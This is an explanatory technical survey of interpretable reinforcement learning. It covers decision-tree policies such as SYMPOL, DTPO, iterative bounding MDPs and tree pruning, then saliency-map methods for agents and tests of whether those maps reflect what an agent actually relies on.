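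SYMPOL ignores the rounding when it calculates gradients, a method called the straight-through estimator. With x = 3 and t = 2, σ(1) is 0.73, which rounds to 1. Raising the threshold t to 2.1 lowers the unrounded value to 0.71. The rounded output is still 1, but the change in the unrounded value gives training a nonzero gradient. SYMPOL handles the choice of the highest-scoring input the same way, so PPO can train the whole tree at once, including the action probabilities in its leaves.

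PPO also needs a value function, usually called the critic. It is used only during training and nobody has to read it, so Marton and colleagues keep it as a neural network. When they gave the critic the same tree architecture and settings as the policy, the average score for balancing a pole on a cart fell from 500 to 136. No other change they tested hurt performance as much across the five control tasks. Training trees is also unstable, because a new test near the top can send many states to different leaves. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount.

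Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, object that the gradients are computed from a different function than the one that selects actions. In the example, one gives 0.73 and the other 1. They argue that such errors may build up over the many steps of reinforcement learning. Their method writes a tree as a network of ReLU units with exactly the same outputs, so the gradients need no approximation. On tasks with up to 10 actions and 32 inputs, its trees matched the networks. However, the trees are oblique, so they lose much of the readability that SYMPOL was designed to keep.

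### What SYMPOL's trees score

Marton and colleagues tested the policies on five control tasks, averaging over five training runs with five episodes each. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Policy | Pole on cart | Two-part arm | Lunar lander | Car on hill | Pendulum | Average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 | 50.5 |
| Distilled tree, 5 levels | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 | 60.3 |
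| Distilled tree, 8 levels | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 | 291.6 |
| Soft tree | 500 | −77 | −124 | −4 | −310 | – |
| Soft tree converted to one-input tests | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 | 16.5 |
| Network | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 | – |

SYMPOL's trees have seven levels and room for 255 nodes. They average about 50 nodes after pruning, which removes tests whose outcome is already settled, for example by an earlier test on the same input. The soft trees score about as well on three tasks but are much harder to read. Converting them to trees that test one input at a time makes them readable but ruins most of their scores.

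The distilled trees were at a disadvantage because Marton and colleagues trained them on only 25 runs of the network, without the interactive loop of DAgger. But VIPER, which uses such a loop, did little better in a further comparison, scoring 480 on the pole-balancing task and −169 on the lunar-landing task with trees eight levels deep.

Marton and colleagues use "information loss" to mean the gap between the policy that was trained and the policy that runs. SYMPOL has no such gap because it runs the same tree it trains. That tree can still perform much worse than a network, scoring 298 points lower on the lander task.

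The method does better in grid worlds, where each input records what is on a nearby square, such as a wall or lava. In one lava-crossing task, SYMPOL scored 0.953, compared with 0.801 for VIPER and 0.760 for the network. These inputs let the tree test directly for what matters, such as whether there is lava ahead, without combining many thresholds.

### Finding a wrongly learned goal by reading the tree

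In the grid world DistShift, the agent must walk around lava to reach a goal. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. SYMPOL and the other methods all solved the task. When Marton and colleagues read SYMPOL's tree, they found that the agent had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. The wall led to the goal, so the agent reached it without having learned to go there.

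Marton and colleagues then moved the goal and the lava. In one run the agent got stuck at the lava, and in another it walked past the goal first. Unreadable policies failed in the same way, but finding the fault in those takes a well-chosen test. The researchers retrained SYMPOL with random positions and got a tree with seven decision nodes, the first of which checks whether the goal is on the agent's left. This tree solved the new layouts.

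The example is persuasive, but the conditions were favourable because DistShift was designed to expose this kind of failure, so the researchers knew what to look for, and the tree was small. The retrained tree also has a questionable branch that they do not discuss. If there is a wall two squares ahead, the goal is diagonally ahead to the right, and there is no lava on the right, the agent moves forward without checking for lava directly in front. That layout may never occur in their environment, but a reader can quickly find the gap by reading the tree.

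### Refitting the tree after every batch

Decision tree policy optimization (DTPO), which Vos and Verwer (2024) introduce in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, needs no gradient through the tree. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimate the advantage of each action taken.
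2. For each visited state, calculate the action probabilities that a gradient step would produce.
3. Fit a completely new tree to these probabilities with the usual CART-style procedure.
4. Keep the new tree only if it improves the objective.

Suppose the agent in the encounter assigns hold, climb and descend a probability of one third each, then descends in state A, and this has an advantage of 1. With a step size of 1, the new targets are about 0.58 for descending and 0.21 for each of the other actions. The slope applies to the probabilities, which change smoothly, and the new tree only has to fit these targets. At the end, each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

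Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. Neither was better overall, and the results largely depended on VIPER's teacher, a DQN. In a three-dimensional maze, the DQN learned nothing, so both it and VIPER scored 0, while DTPO scored 49.3. On a slippery 12 × 12 grid, the DQN did well, and VIPER reached the goal 62% of the time, while DTPO did so 15% of the time. Direct training removes the dependence on a good teacher, but it can get stuck where a teacher would have helped. DTPO also needs large batches, because it builds each tree anew and loses anything missing from the current batch.

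A tree with four leaves could balance the pole almost perfectly, essentially by moving the cart towards the side where the pole leans. Swinging the pole up from below needed at least 64 leaves. Vos and Verwer explain parts of a swing-up tree limited to 32 leaves, mainly those that bring the cart back from the edges of the track. They don't explain the central part, which swings the pole up and balances it, and they concede that the whole tree may be too large to interpret.

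### Turning the tests into actions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) changes the task and leaves the learning algorithm mostly unchanged. Before each real action, the agent may take information-gathering actions, each of which compares one input with one threshold. The policy sees only a lower and an upper bound for each input, which these comparisons tighten. A real action resets the bounds. Since the policy always chooses the same action for the same bounds, it is equivalent to a decision tree, which can be recovered by following both outcomes of every comparison. The policy can therefore be trained as a neural network and then replaced by a tree that makes the same decisions.

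In state A of the encounter, an agent following the exact tree from the previous section would make four comparisons and then descend. Each comparison carries a small penalty, so training favours short trees. In a task that requires making items in the right order, the best version needed a tree about four levels deep, while VIPER needed about six levels for the same perfect score.

Another of their tasks shows why copying a good policy can work poorly when the tree must be small. A vehicle travels 50 units along a road with three lanes. The first lane gives 10% less reward, and the other two have potholes that each subtract 5. A policy that accounts for every pothole weaves between the lanes and can score close to 50. A shallow tree can't store the position of every pothole, so it does better to stay in the first lane and score 45. VIPER's shallow trees copied the weaving and hit potholes.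 One version of Topin and colleagues' method found trees with about one level that scored 45.4.

This approach scales poorly, because one decision in the encounter becomes up to five steps and each new input adds more possible comparisons. The policy also can't distinguish between two states that have produced the same answers so far, even if they need different actions. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) reports tests of the method on toy problems with 16 data points and two inputs, each solvable by a two-level tree. None of the algorithms consistently found the best tree. Topin and colleagues trained with PPO and a variant of DQN, which learn from ordinary runs, so Vos and Verwer seem mistaken in objecting that the method requires a complete description of the environment.

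### Growing a large copy and cutting it down

The alternative is to copy the network into a large tree and then prune the parts the tree doesn't need. Ringer and Tokic (2026) do this in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. They distilled networks for ten tasks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. Most trees scored close to the networks they copied, but scores fell from 8,898 to 5,023 on HalfCheetah and from 3,917 to 1,815 on Walker2D, both simulated robots. On the lunar lander, the tree scored 233 and the network 149, perhaps because the network had overfitted.

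Ringer and Tokic then compared three ways of pruning. The simplest cuts off everything below a given depth. Another turns a node into a leaf when nearly all of its examples have the same action. The third, which worked best on most tasks, removes the nodes that the agent visits least, runs the smaller tree, and undoes the change if the return drops too far. For a version of the lunar lander with continuous thrust, where the teacher scored 262, this gave the following results:

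| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 33 | 194.1 | 119.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves gets 87% of the return of the tree with 1,024. The scores are noisy, so part of its lead over the trees closest to it in size is probably luck, but the three smallest trees all beat the one with 116 leaves. A tree with 32 leaves has 63 nodes, close to the 55 with which SYMPOL scored −57 on the lander task. The tasks and training differ, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that SYMPOL's low score came less from the size of its trees than from the difficulty of finding a good one.

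Pruning by visits can remove branches that matter for safety. Suppose a branch matters in one run out of a thousand, and removing it lowers that run's return by 0.7, as holding instead of descending does in state A. The average return then falls by 0.0007, too little to notice in a table like this one. Ringer and Tokic recognize that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but their check on the average return protects only nodes whose removal lowers the return noticeably in the test runs. They also acknowledge that the number of leaves is only a proxy for readability, since a larger tree with clear inputs may be easier to follow than a small one with obscure inputs.

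### Better inputs and a jittery controller

Choosing better inputs can shrink a tree more than any pruning. Whether a falling pole needs a push depends on its angle and its speed together, which is another sloping boundary that one-input tests can only follow in small steps. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, added an input called "pole urgency":

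urgency = angle + K × angular speed,

where K is a fixed weight. One threshold on urgency does the work of many such steps. A distilled tree with seven levels then kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, as its teacher did.

But the two controllers moved the cart very differently, which the success rate does not show. The network varied its force smoothly, while each leaf of the tree outputs one fixed force. When the pole crossed a threshold, the force jumped, and the tree kept switching rapidly between pushing left and pushing right. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that this chattering could wear out real hardware, and suggest smoothing the output with a filter. They also describe their results as a mathematical proof that the pole's swing stays within bounds, which 50 simulated episodes cannot provide. They report a swing of about 0.5 radians to either side, which is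 larger than the 0.209 radians at which they say the pole counts as fallen.

Some tasks already have inputs that suit a decision tree. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a PPO agent that reconnects parts of a simulated power grid to prevent overloads. Many of the inputs record which part is connected where. A tree with 100 leaves kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for its teacher, whose training had probably not finished. The tree relied mainly on the connections, while the teacher relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, so the tree is a poor guide to how the teacher makes decisions.

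### Why trees need objects instead of pixels

Trees that test one input at a time are especially poorly suited to images, because a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. On a screen 84 pixels wide, a tree must test all 84 pixels in a row to establish that a one-pixel ball is not there. If it had the ball's height as an input, it would need only one test. Vos and Verwer left image-based tasks out of their comparison for this reason.

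The usual remedy is to give the tree a list of objects and their coordinates. *OCAtari* (2023) provides such lists for Atari games, taken either from the console's memory or from the picture. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues distilled Atari agents into trees with object coordinates as inputs. When each test used only one input, no tree came close to the networks, however many nodes it had. Success in these games often depends on where one object is relative to another, so they also allowed tests on the difference between two inputs. The difference between the heights of the ball and paddle shows which way to move, and the difference between an object's present and previous positions gives its speed. With 64 nodes, these trees matched or beat the networks on six of eight games and came close on the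 other two. VIPER's weighting made no difference to the size of the Pong trees, although it had made them much smaller in the original VIPER experiments, which used a different implementation of the game.

The difference between two inputs is still easy to read, but there are many pairs: a game with 200 inputs has 19,900. In some games, the pairs used up the computer's memory until Kohler and colleagues removed inputs that never change.

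Using a list of objects also requires someone to decide correctly what belongs on it. *OCAtari* normally leaves out the background. This is harmless in Pong, but in Pacman the background includes the maze, and an agent without it may struggle to learn where the walls are. Kohler and colleagues read their coordinates from the game's memory, where they are reliable. A robot with a camera needs a detector instead, which is usually another neural network. If the detector misses an object, the robot can drive into it even though every test in the tree looks sensible.

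## How saliency maps for agents are computed

Computing a saliency map does not require changing the network or supplying a list of objects. An ideal explanation would trace the whole chain of causes from input to output, as *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019) notes, but most methods only give each input one score.

Of the 32 works on saliency maps in Saulières's survey, 15 use an attention mechanism, a part of the network that weights regions of the image while the agent decides. The mechanism produces the map as a by-product, but this usually works only for agents built with one. Of the other works, 10 alter the input and measure how the output changes, and 7 use gradients. Most of these can explain existing agents. A further 15 works apply general-purpose methods such as Shapley values. Saulières reserves the term "saliency map" for images, but most of the calculations also work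 on lists of numbers, such as the two in the aircraft encounter.

### Gradients

A gradient map uses the machinery of gradient descent to find how an output f changes when an input, instead of a weight, moves slightly:

score of input i = ∂f(s) / ∂sᵢ

The calculation requires the state, a choice of output and access to the network's weights. It gives one signed score per input, or 28,224 scores for the Atari network. This method takes the least compute, with one forward pass for the output and one backward pass for all the scores. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows that for a linear model, each input's score is its weight.

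Grad-CAM, a popular variant for image networks, uses gradients to weight the network's internal feature maps, which record where the network has detected particular patterns in the image. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. It takes about the same amount of computation, and according to Saulières, it works without changing or retraining the network.

In state A of the encounter, descending gives more separation than the formula takes into account. Changing the intruder's altitude by a foot or the time until the aircraft meet by a second therefore leaves the Q-value of descending at 0.9, so both gradients are zero. The agent would have climbed if the intruder had been 100 feet below it instead of 100 feet above, so altitude did matter, even though the map, read at face value, implies that neither altitude nor time did.

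Gradients vanish where an output has saturated, or levelled off, and this also happens in agents that output probabilities. If a network gives an action a probability of 0.999, small changes to even a very important input barely change that probability, so the saliency map for a confident decision can be nearly blank.

Integrated gradients, a variant that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also examines, averages the gradient along a straight path from a chosen baseline to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. For the value of descending in state A, a baseline of h = 0 and τ = 0 gives attributions of 0.17 for altitude and 0.83 for time, which add up to the full rise from −0.1 to 0.9. A baseline of h = 0 and τ = 20 again gives zero for both, because the value is flat along the whole path. The method avoids saturation only if the baseline lies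 outside the flat region.

### Which output the map explains

An agent offers several outputs to explain. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, extend the earlier warning about Q-values to saliency maps: a map of one Q-value may show what makes the situation good, not why the agent preferred one action. Subtracting the Q-value of an alternative removes whatever the two actions share. The gradients in state A show how much the choice matters:

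| Output explained | Value in state A | Gradient per foot of h | Gradient per second of τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(descend) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| V, the value of the state | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Q(descend) − Q(climb) | 0.2 | 0.002 | −0.05 |
| Q(descend) − Q(hold) | 0.7 | −0.002 | 0 |

A higher intruder makes descending more attractive relative to climbing, because a climbing ownship must pass through the intruder's altitude, but less attractive relative to holding, because holding already leaves a larger gap. The intruder's altitude therefore gets opposite signs in the two margins, and both are correct. A user who asks "why descend?" usually has an alternative in mind, and the map should explain the margin over that alternative.

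The gradients for altitude and time can't be compared directly, because one is per foot and the other per second. If the agent received altitude in hundreds of feet, the altitude gradient would have a magnitude of 0.2, larger than that of the time gradient. Pixels all share one scale, so this problem is easy to overlook when applying a method designed for images to measurements.

### Blurring part of the screen

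Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to read. They point out that following a gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, towards screens with no physical meaning. Their own method makes a change that people can understand: it blurs a small region, so that the agent is less certain what is there. For a screen I and a location (i, j), the altered screen is

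I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M,

where A is a blurred copy of the screen and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades out over several pixels. A grey square would hide the region too, but it would also add a colour and edges to which the network might react.

The agents in this study have one network with two kinds of output, a policy and an estimate of the state's value. Each location gets a score for both:

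policy score = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

value score = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here u is the list of numbers, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues compare these numbers instead of the probabilities because this produced sharper maps. The method blurs only the current screen and does not change the agent's memory of earlier screens.

The method needs no access to the weights, but it must run the network again for every location it scores. Greydanus and colleagues therefore score only every fifth pixel in each direction and fill in the rest. An 80 × 80 screen requires 256 altered copies, so a 2,000-frame video requires about half a million runs of the network.

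The policy and value maps often highlight different things. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the trained agent's policy map highlighted the ball and paddle. Its value map highlighted the corner of the wall where the agent was digging a tunnel, a tactic that brings many points later. In Space Invaders, an alien appeared in the policy map when the agent began to aim at it and in the value map shortly before the hit. Merging the two maps would hide whether an object affects the agent's next move or its estimate of future reward.

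Both scores are squared, so they show how much a region mattered but not whether it favoured the chosen action. Blurring does not change a region of uniform colour, so a corridor can get a score of zero even if the agent turned into it because it was empty.

### The replacement value

With numbers instead of pixels there is nothing to blur, so someone must choose a value to replace the original. In state A, replacing the altitude h while keeping τ at 20 seconds gives:

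| h | Q(hold) | Q(climb) | Q(descend) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (actual) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | descend |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | descend |
| −100 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | climb |
| 600 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | hold |

Setting the altitude input to zero describes an intruder at exactly the same altitude, which is not a neutral situation. Climbing and descending then tie, and the agent still descends because of its tie-break. An analyst who tried only zero would therefore conclude that altitude played no part in the choice, while one who tried −100 would conclude that altitude decided it. A perturbation score always compares the actual state with a particular alternative, so an analyst should report the replacement value with the map, and preferably try several.

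### SARFA: changes specific to the chosen action

Even with a sensible replacement, replacing an input can change the outputs for reasons that have little to do with the chosen action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which White's best move is to trap Black's rook and queen with a bishop. Removing White's queen changes the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight it, although it has no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn changes the policy by making a different bishop move more attractive, so the pawn is highlighted too, although it has nothing to do with why the chosen move works.

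Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to filter out both effects. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b),

with the sum running over all actions b. If â is the chosen action and s′ the altered state, the specificity is

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).

A change that raises or lowers all Q-values equally leaves the shares as they were, so Δp is zero. For relevance, SARFA computes the shares again among the other actions only, before and after the change. It measures how far they have shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and converts this to K = 1 / (1 + D). The final score is the harmonic mean of the two,

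S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp),

which is low if either part is low.

SARFA needs a Q-value for every action but no access to the weights. It runs the agent once per altered input, so at most 64 times for a chessboard. Puri and colleagues used it on the chess program Stockfish as well as on trained agents, and chess players solved more puzzles with its maps than with maps from two earlier methods.

One of those is the method of Greydanus and colleagues. The other, by Iyer and colleagues, simply takes the fall in the Q-value of the chosen action, Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â). The encounter shows how the methods differ. In this table the Q-values stand in for the numbers u in the policy score, and each score is for altitude in state A:

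| h changed to | New action | Value score | Policy score | Fall in Q(descend) | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | descend | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 |
| −100 | climb | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 600 | hold | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.08 |

The policy score is the same for 0 and −100, although only −100 changes the action. The fall in Q(descend) is zero for 600, although the agent stops descending. SARFA does best here because it gives the lowest score to 0, the only replacement that doesn't change the action. But it scores 600 about half as high as −100, even though both change the action. With the intruder at 600 feet, holding becomes much better and climbing much worse, and SARFA lowers the score for such changes in the other actions' values, as if they made altitude less relevant to descending. Yet the value of holding is part of the reason the agent descended in state A, since it did so largely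 because holding was unsafe.

SARFA's scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the agent's choices, but it raises the score for −100 from 0.15 to 0.86. Scores therefore can't be compared between agents with different reward scales.

### Shapley values

All the perturbation methods so far change one input or region at a time, and so can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among its players, take every combination into account. Let v(C) be the result when only the inputs in the set C are known. With n inputs, the score of input i is

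φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over all sets C that leave out i. This is the average change when i becomes known, over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. The scores add up to the difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing. Inputs that always make the same difference get the same score, and an input that never makes a difference gets zero. With one further condition, on how the scores of combined games add up, this is the only possible way to divide the credit.

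For an agent, the result v could be any of several quantities. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that earlier studies applied the method to a policy or a value function without working out what the scores meant. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates three targets: behaviour (how likely the agent is to take an action), outcome (the return it earns) and prediction (an estimate of that return).

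Suppose the agent in the encounter meets only states A, B and C, and each equally often. It descends in A and holds in the other two. Knowing nothing, it would descend with probability 1/3. An altitude of 100 feet occurs only in A, so knowing it raises the probability to 1. A time of 20 seconds occurs in both A and B, so knowing only that gives 1/2. The behaviour score of altitude in state A is therefore the average of its effect when it becomes known first and its effect when it becomes known last:

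φ = ½ [ (1 − 1/3) + (1 − 1/2) ] = 0.58.

The other scores are computed the same way. For the outcome score, the agent has limited knowledge only when making the present choice, and the return is calculated from the Q-values in state A.

| Target in state A | Altitude | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of descending | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Outcome: return earned | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
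| Prediction: estimated value of the state | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.07 |

Each row adds up, apart from rounding. Knowing the altitude helps the agent, since without it the agent would probably hold and earn only 0.2. It also lowers the prediction, because state A is slightly worse than B and C. Someone who mistook the prediction scores for the outcome scores would conclude that the altitude reading harms the agent.

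Beechey and colleagues give an example from noughts and crosses in which the agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the value of every position is zero. All nine squares therefore get a prediction score of zero, even when two of the opponent's marks threaten to complete a line and the agent must block it. The problem is the same as in state A, where the value is also flat, and averaging over every combination of squares does not fix it. The outcome scores do credit the two marks, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. A feature can also affect behaviour without affecting the outcome. If a road sign makes an agent turn left but both roads are equally short, the sign explains the turn and contributes nothing to the return.

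The replacement problem returns when we define "unknown". In the calculation above, v averages over the states the agent visits that match the known inputs. According to Beechey and colleagues, the popular software package SHAP instead treated inputs as independent. In the encounter, treating inputs as independent adds an intruder 100 feet above and two seconds away, a combination that never occurs in the three states. The agent would hold there, so the behaviour score of time rises from 0.08 to 0.17. Such impossible combinations are a serious drawback, but the independent version always gives zero to an input that the model never uses. The other version can give an unused input credit because it is correlated with one that the model does use. That may be the worse mistake for an engineer who wants to know which sensors an agent depends on.

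The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows with 2ⁿ times the number of states, because computing v for each subset of the n inputs requires averaging over states. Beechey and colleagues computed them exactly for a small version of Minesweeper with 16 squares, or 65,536 subsets, and about 175,000 states. For the Atari network, the number of subsets has about 8,500 digits.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train additional networks to estimate the scores. One network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities when some inputs are hidden, and another learns to output the Shapley values of all inputs at once. A final correction makes the scores add up to the total being explained. After training, explaining a new state takes little more than running these networks. Outcomes are harder to explain, because each pair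 of a state and a subset of inputs defines a slightly different policy, and the method has to estimate the return of each one. Beechey and Şimşek use a single value network for all these pairs. They prove that an optimal solution to the training problem gives exact scores for behaviour, but real training may not reach it, so the reader has to trust that the additional networks are accurate enough.

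### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, takes the output and divides it among the network's units, working backwards one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs. The simplest rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ) Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ is the relevance of a unit in the later layer, aᵢ the activity of a unit in the earlier layer, and wᵢⱼ the weight between them. Each unit passes its relevance back in proportion to what it received from the units before it, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Constants in the network also take a share.

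Around state A, the value of climbing is 0.05τ − 0.002h − 0.1. Time therefore gets a relevance of 1.0, altitude −0.2 and the constant −0.1, which add up to the Q-value of 0.7. The value of descending is a constant 0.9 around state A, so the constant gets a relevance of 0.9 and both inputs get zero. In a network of ReLU units, this simplest rule is equivalent to multiplying each gradient by its input, so it has the same problem with saturation. Practical versions use modified rules in some layers. *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, by Huber, Schiller and André, adapts the method to Atari agents.

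The method needs access to the network's weights and internal activity, but only one forward and one backward pass. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, chose it because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and take less computation than perturbation maps. They also reduced each map to a few numbers by adding up the relevance of all pixels that belong to an object, such as the paddle in Pong. They averaged these totals over a fixed set of 50 screens to track how much an agent relies on each object during training. Because the screens stay the same, any change must come from the network. Different methods can produce different maps of the same decision, so they repeated their main results with gradients and perturbations.

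### LEG: fitting a line to sampled changes

The linearly estimated gradient (LEG) combines perturbation with the idea of a slope. Luo, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, define it as the linear function that best matches the output's changes in a neighbourhood of the state s₀:

γ = the g that minimises the expected value of [ f(s₀ + z) − f(s₀) − g · z ]²

Here z is a random change drawn from a distribution that the analyst chooses, with an average of zero. If Σ is the covariance matrix of z, which describes how widely the inputs vary and how they vary together, the solution is

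γ = Σ⁻¹ · expected value of [ (f(s₀ + z) − f(s₀)) z ].

In practice, LEG draws n random changes, runs the network on each altered state, and uses the average in place of the expected value. This gives each input a signed score, as a gradient would, but doesn't require access to the weights. f can also be the difference between two outputs, so LEG can explain the margin between two actions.

In state A, suppose the altitude changes by 200 feet up or down with equal probability, while the time stays fixed. (Real uses draw from a continuous distribution, but two values are easier to follow.) At 300 feet, the value of descending is still 0.9. At −100 feet it falls to 0.7. The expected value in the formula is ½ × (−0.2) × (−200) = 20, and the variance is 200² = 40,000, so

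γ = 20 / 40,000 = 0.0005 per foot.

The ordinary gradient was zero, but LEG gives a positive score because some of its samples fall outside the flat region. If the altitude changed by only 50 feet, all samples would stay inside that region and LEG would also give zero. Luo and colleagues warn that small changes can leave the output unchanged, while large ones describe states too different from the one being explained. The margin between descending and climbing is linear in h over the whole range, so changes of 50 and 200 feet both give 0.002 per foot, the same as the gradient. Choosing the right output can therefore make the size of the perturbation matter much less.

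The amount of computation depends on the number of samples. In the basic version, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, which is large for an image. Luo and colleagues reduce it by favouring solutions in which neighbouring pixels have equal scores, since important pixels usually form connected regions. If there are p pixels and s places where neighbouring scores differ, the number of runs grows roughly as s√p. They still used 10,000 runs per colour channel to explain a photo classifier. Solving for the scores themselves took under three seconds for a 28 × 28 image.

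This shortcut does not suit a list of speeds and distances, because neighbouring entries need not have similar scores. *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning* (Guo, Zhou and Wei, 2022) uses the basic version for agents that keep aircraft apart, with the probability of an action as the output f.

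## Whether saliency maps show what the agent relies on

Each score in a saliency map measures how much one output depends on one part of the input, according to a particular calculation. People looking at a map usually want to know why the agent behaves as it does, and they tend to supply the reason themselves. For example, if a Breakout agent digs a tunnel through the wall and the tunnel lights up on the map, a viewer may naturally conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) object in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that the map doesn't test this conclusion. The calculation changes pixels, and the viewer has added the ideas of tunnels and aiming.

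### How researchers used the maps

Atrey and colleagues looked through 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 claims, all about Atari games. Every claim treated the bright areas of the map as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with any further experiment.

Some claims based on saliency maps would be hard to test. One paper reported that a diver in the game Seaquest was "misunderstood as an enemy", and another that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target. Neither paper states what observation would count against its claim. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result. The Breakout claim then becomes that the bricks are salient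 because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there.

### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

They tested three claims of this form with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit the state of the game. If a researcher moves a wall, the game redraws the screen with the wall in its new place, whereas blurring changes only the picture. The agents were trained with A2C, an older algorithm related to PPO. Each test used three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, blurring and masking whole objects.

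One test in Breakout shifted the bricks sideways, along with the tunnel through them. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed salient wherever it was. Instead, its saliency fell when the bricks moved left and rose when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. The saliency depended on the tunnel's location, which is evidence against the agent having a general rule of aiming at tunnels. However, the test measured the saliency map and not where the ball went, so it does not show how the agent plays when the tunnel is somewhere else.

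The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pacman, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to tell where it was on its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, replaced it with random numbers or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, often because it died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between −0.10 and 0.29, depending on the intervention and the type of map. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but gave almost no indication of how much its play would suffer when the score was wrong.

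The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid nearby enemies. In the blur maps, closer enemies did tend to be somewhat more salient during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency ranging from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. But when the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlations were around zero, from −0.13 to 0.13. Something that tends to accompany nearness may have produced the original pattern.

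These tests covered two games and one training algorithm, so they don't show how often such stories fail. They also don't identify the cause of the failures. Huber and colleagues point out that a false hypothesis may come from a map that misrepresents the network or from a person who misreads an accurate map. If the Breakout network responds to tunnels on only one side of the screen, for example, the maps were accurate and the story drawn from them was wrong. Telling which error occurred requires testing the map itself.

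### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced a simple test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. The test replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers, computes the map again and compares it with the original. It then does the same for the next layer down, and so on to the input.

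For image classifiers, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, when the network's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map for a random network as for a trained one. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. With integrated gradients, randomizing several blocks of layers scrambled the positive and negative scores but left the outline of a bird visible, so someone judging by eye could have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

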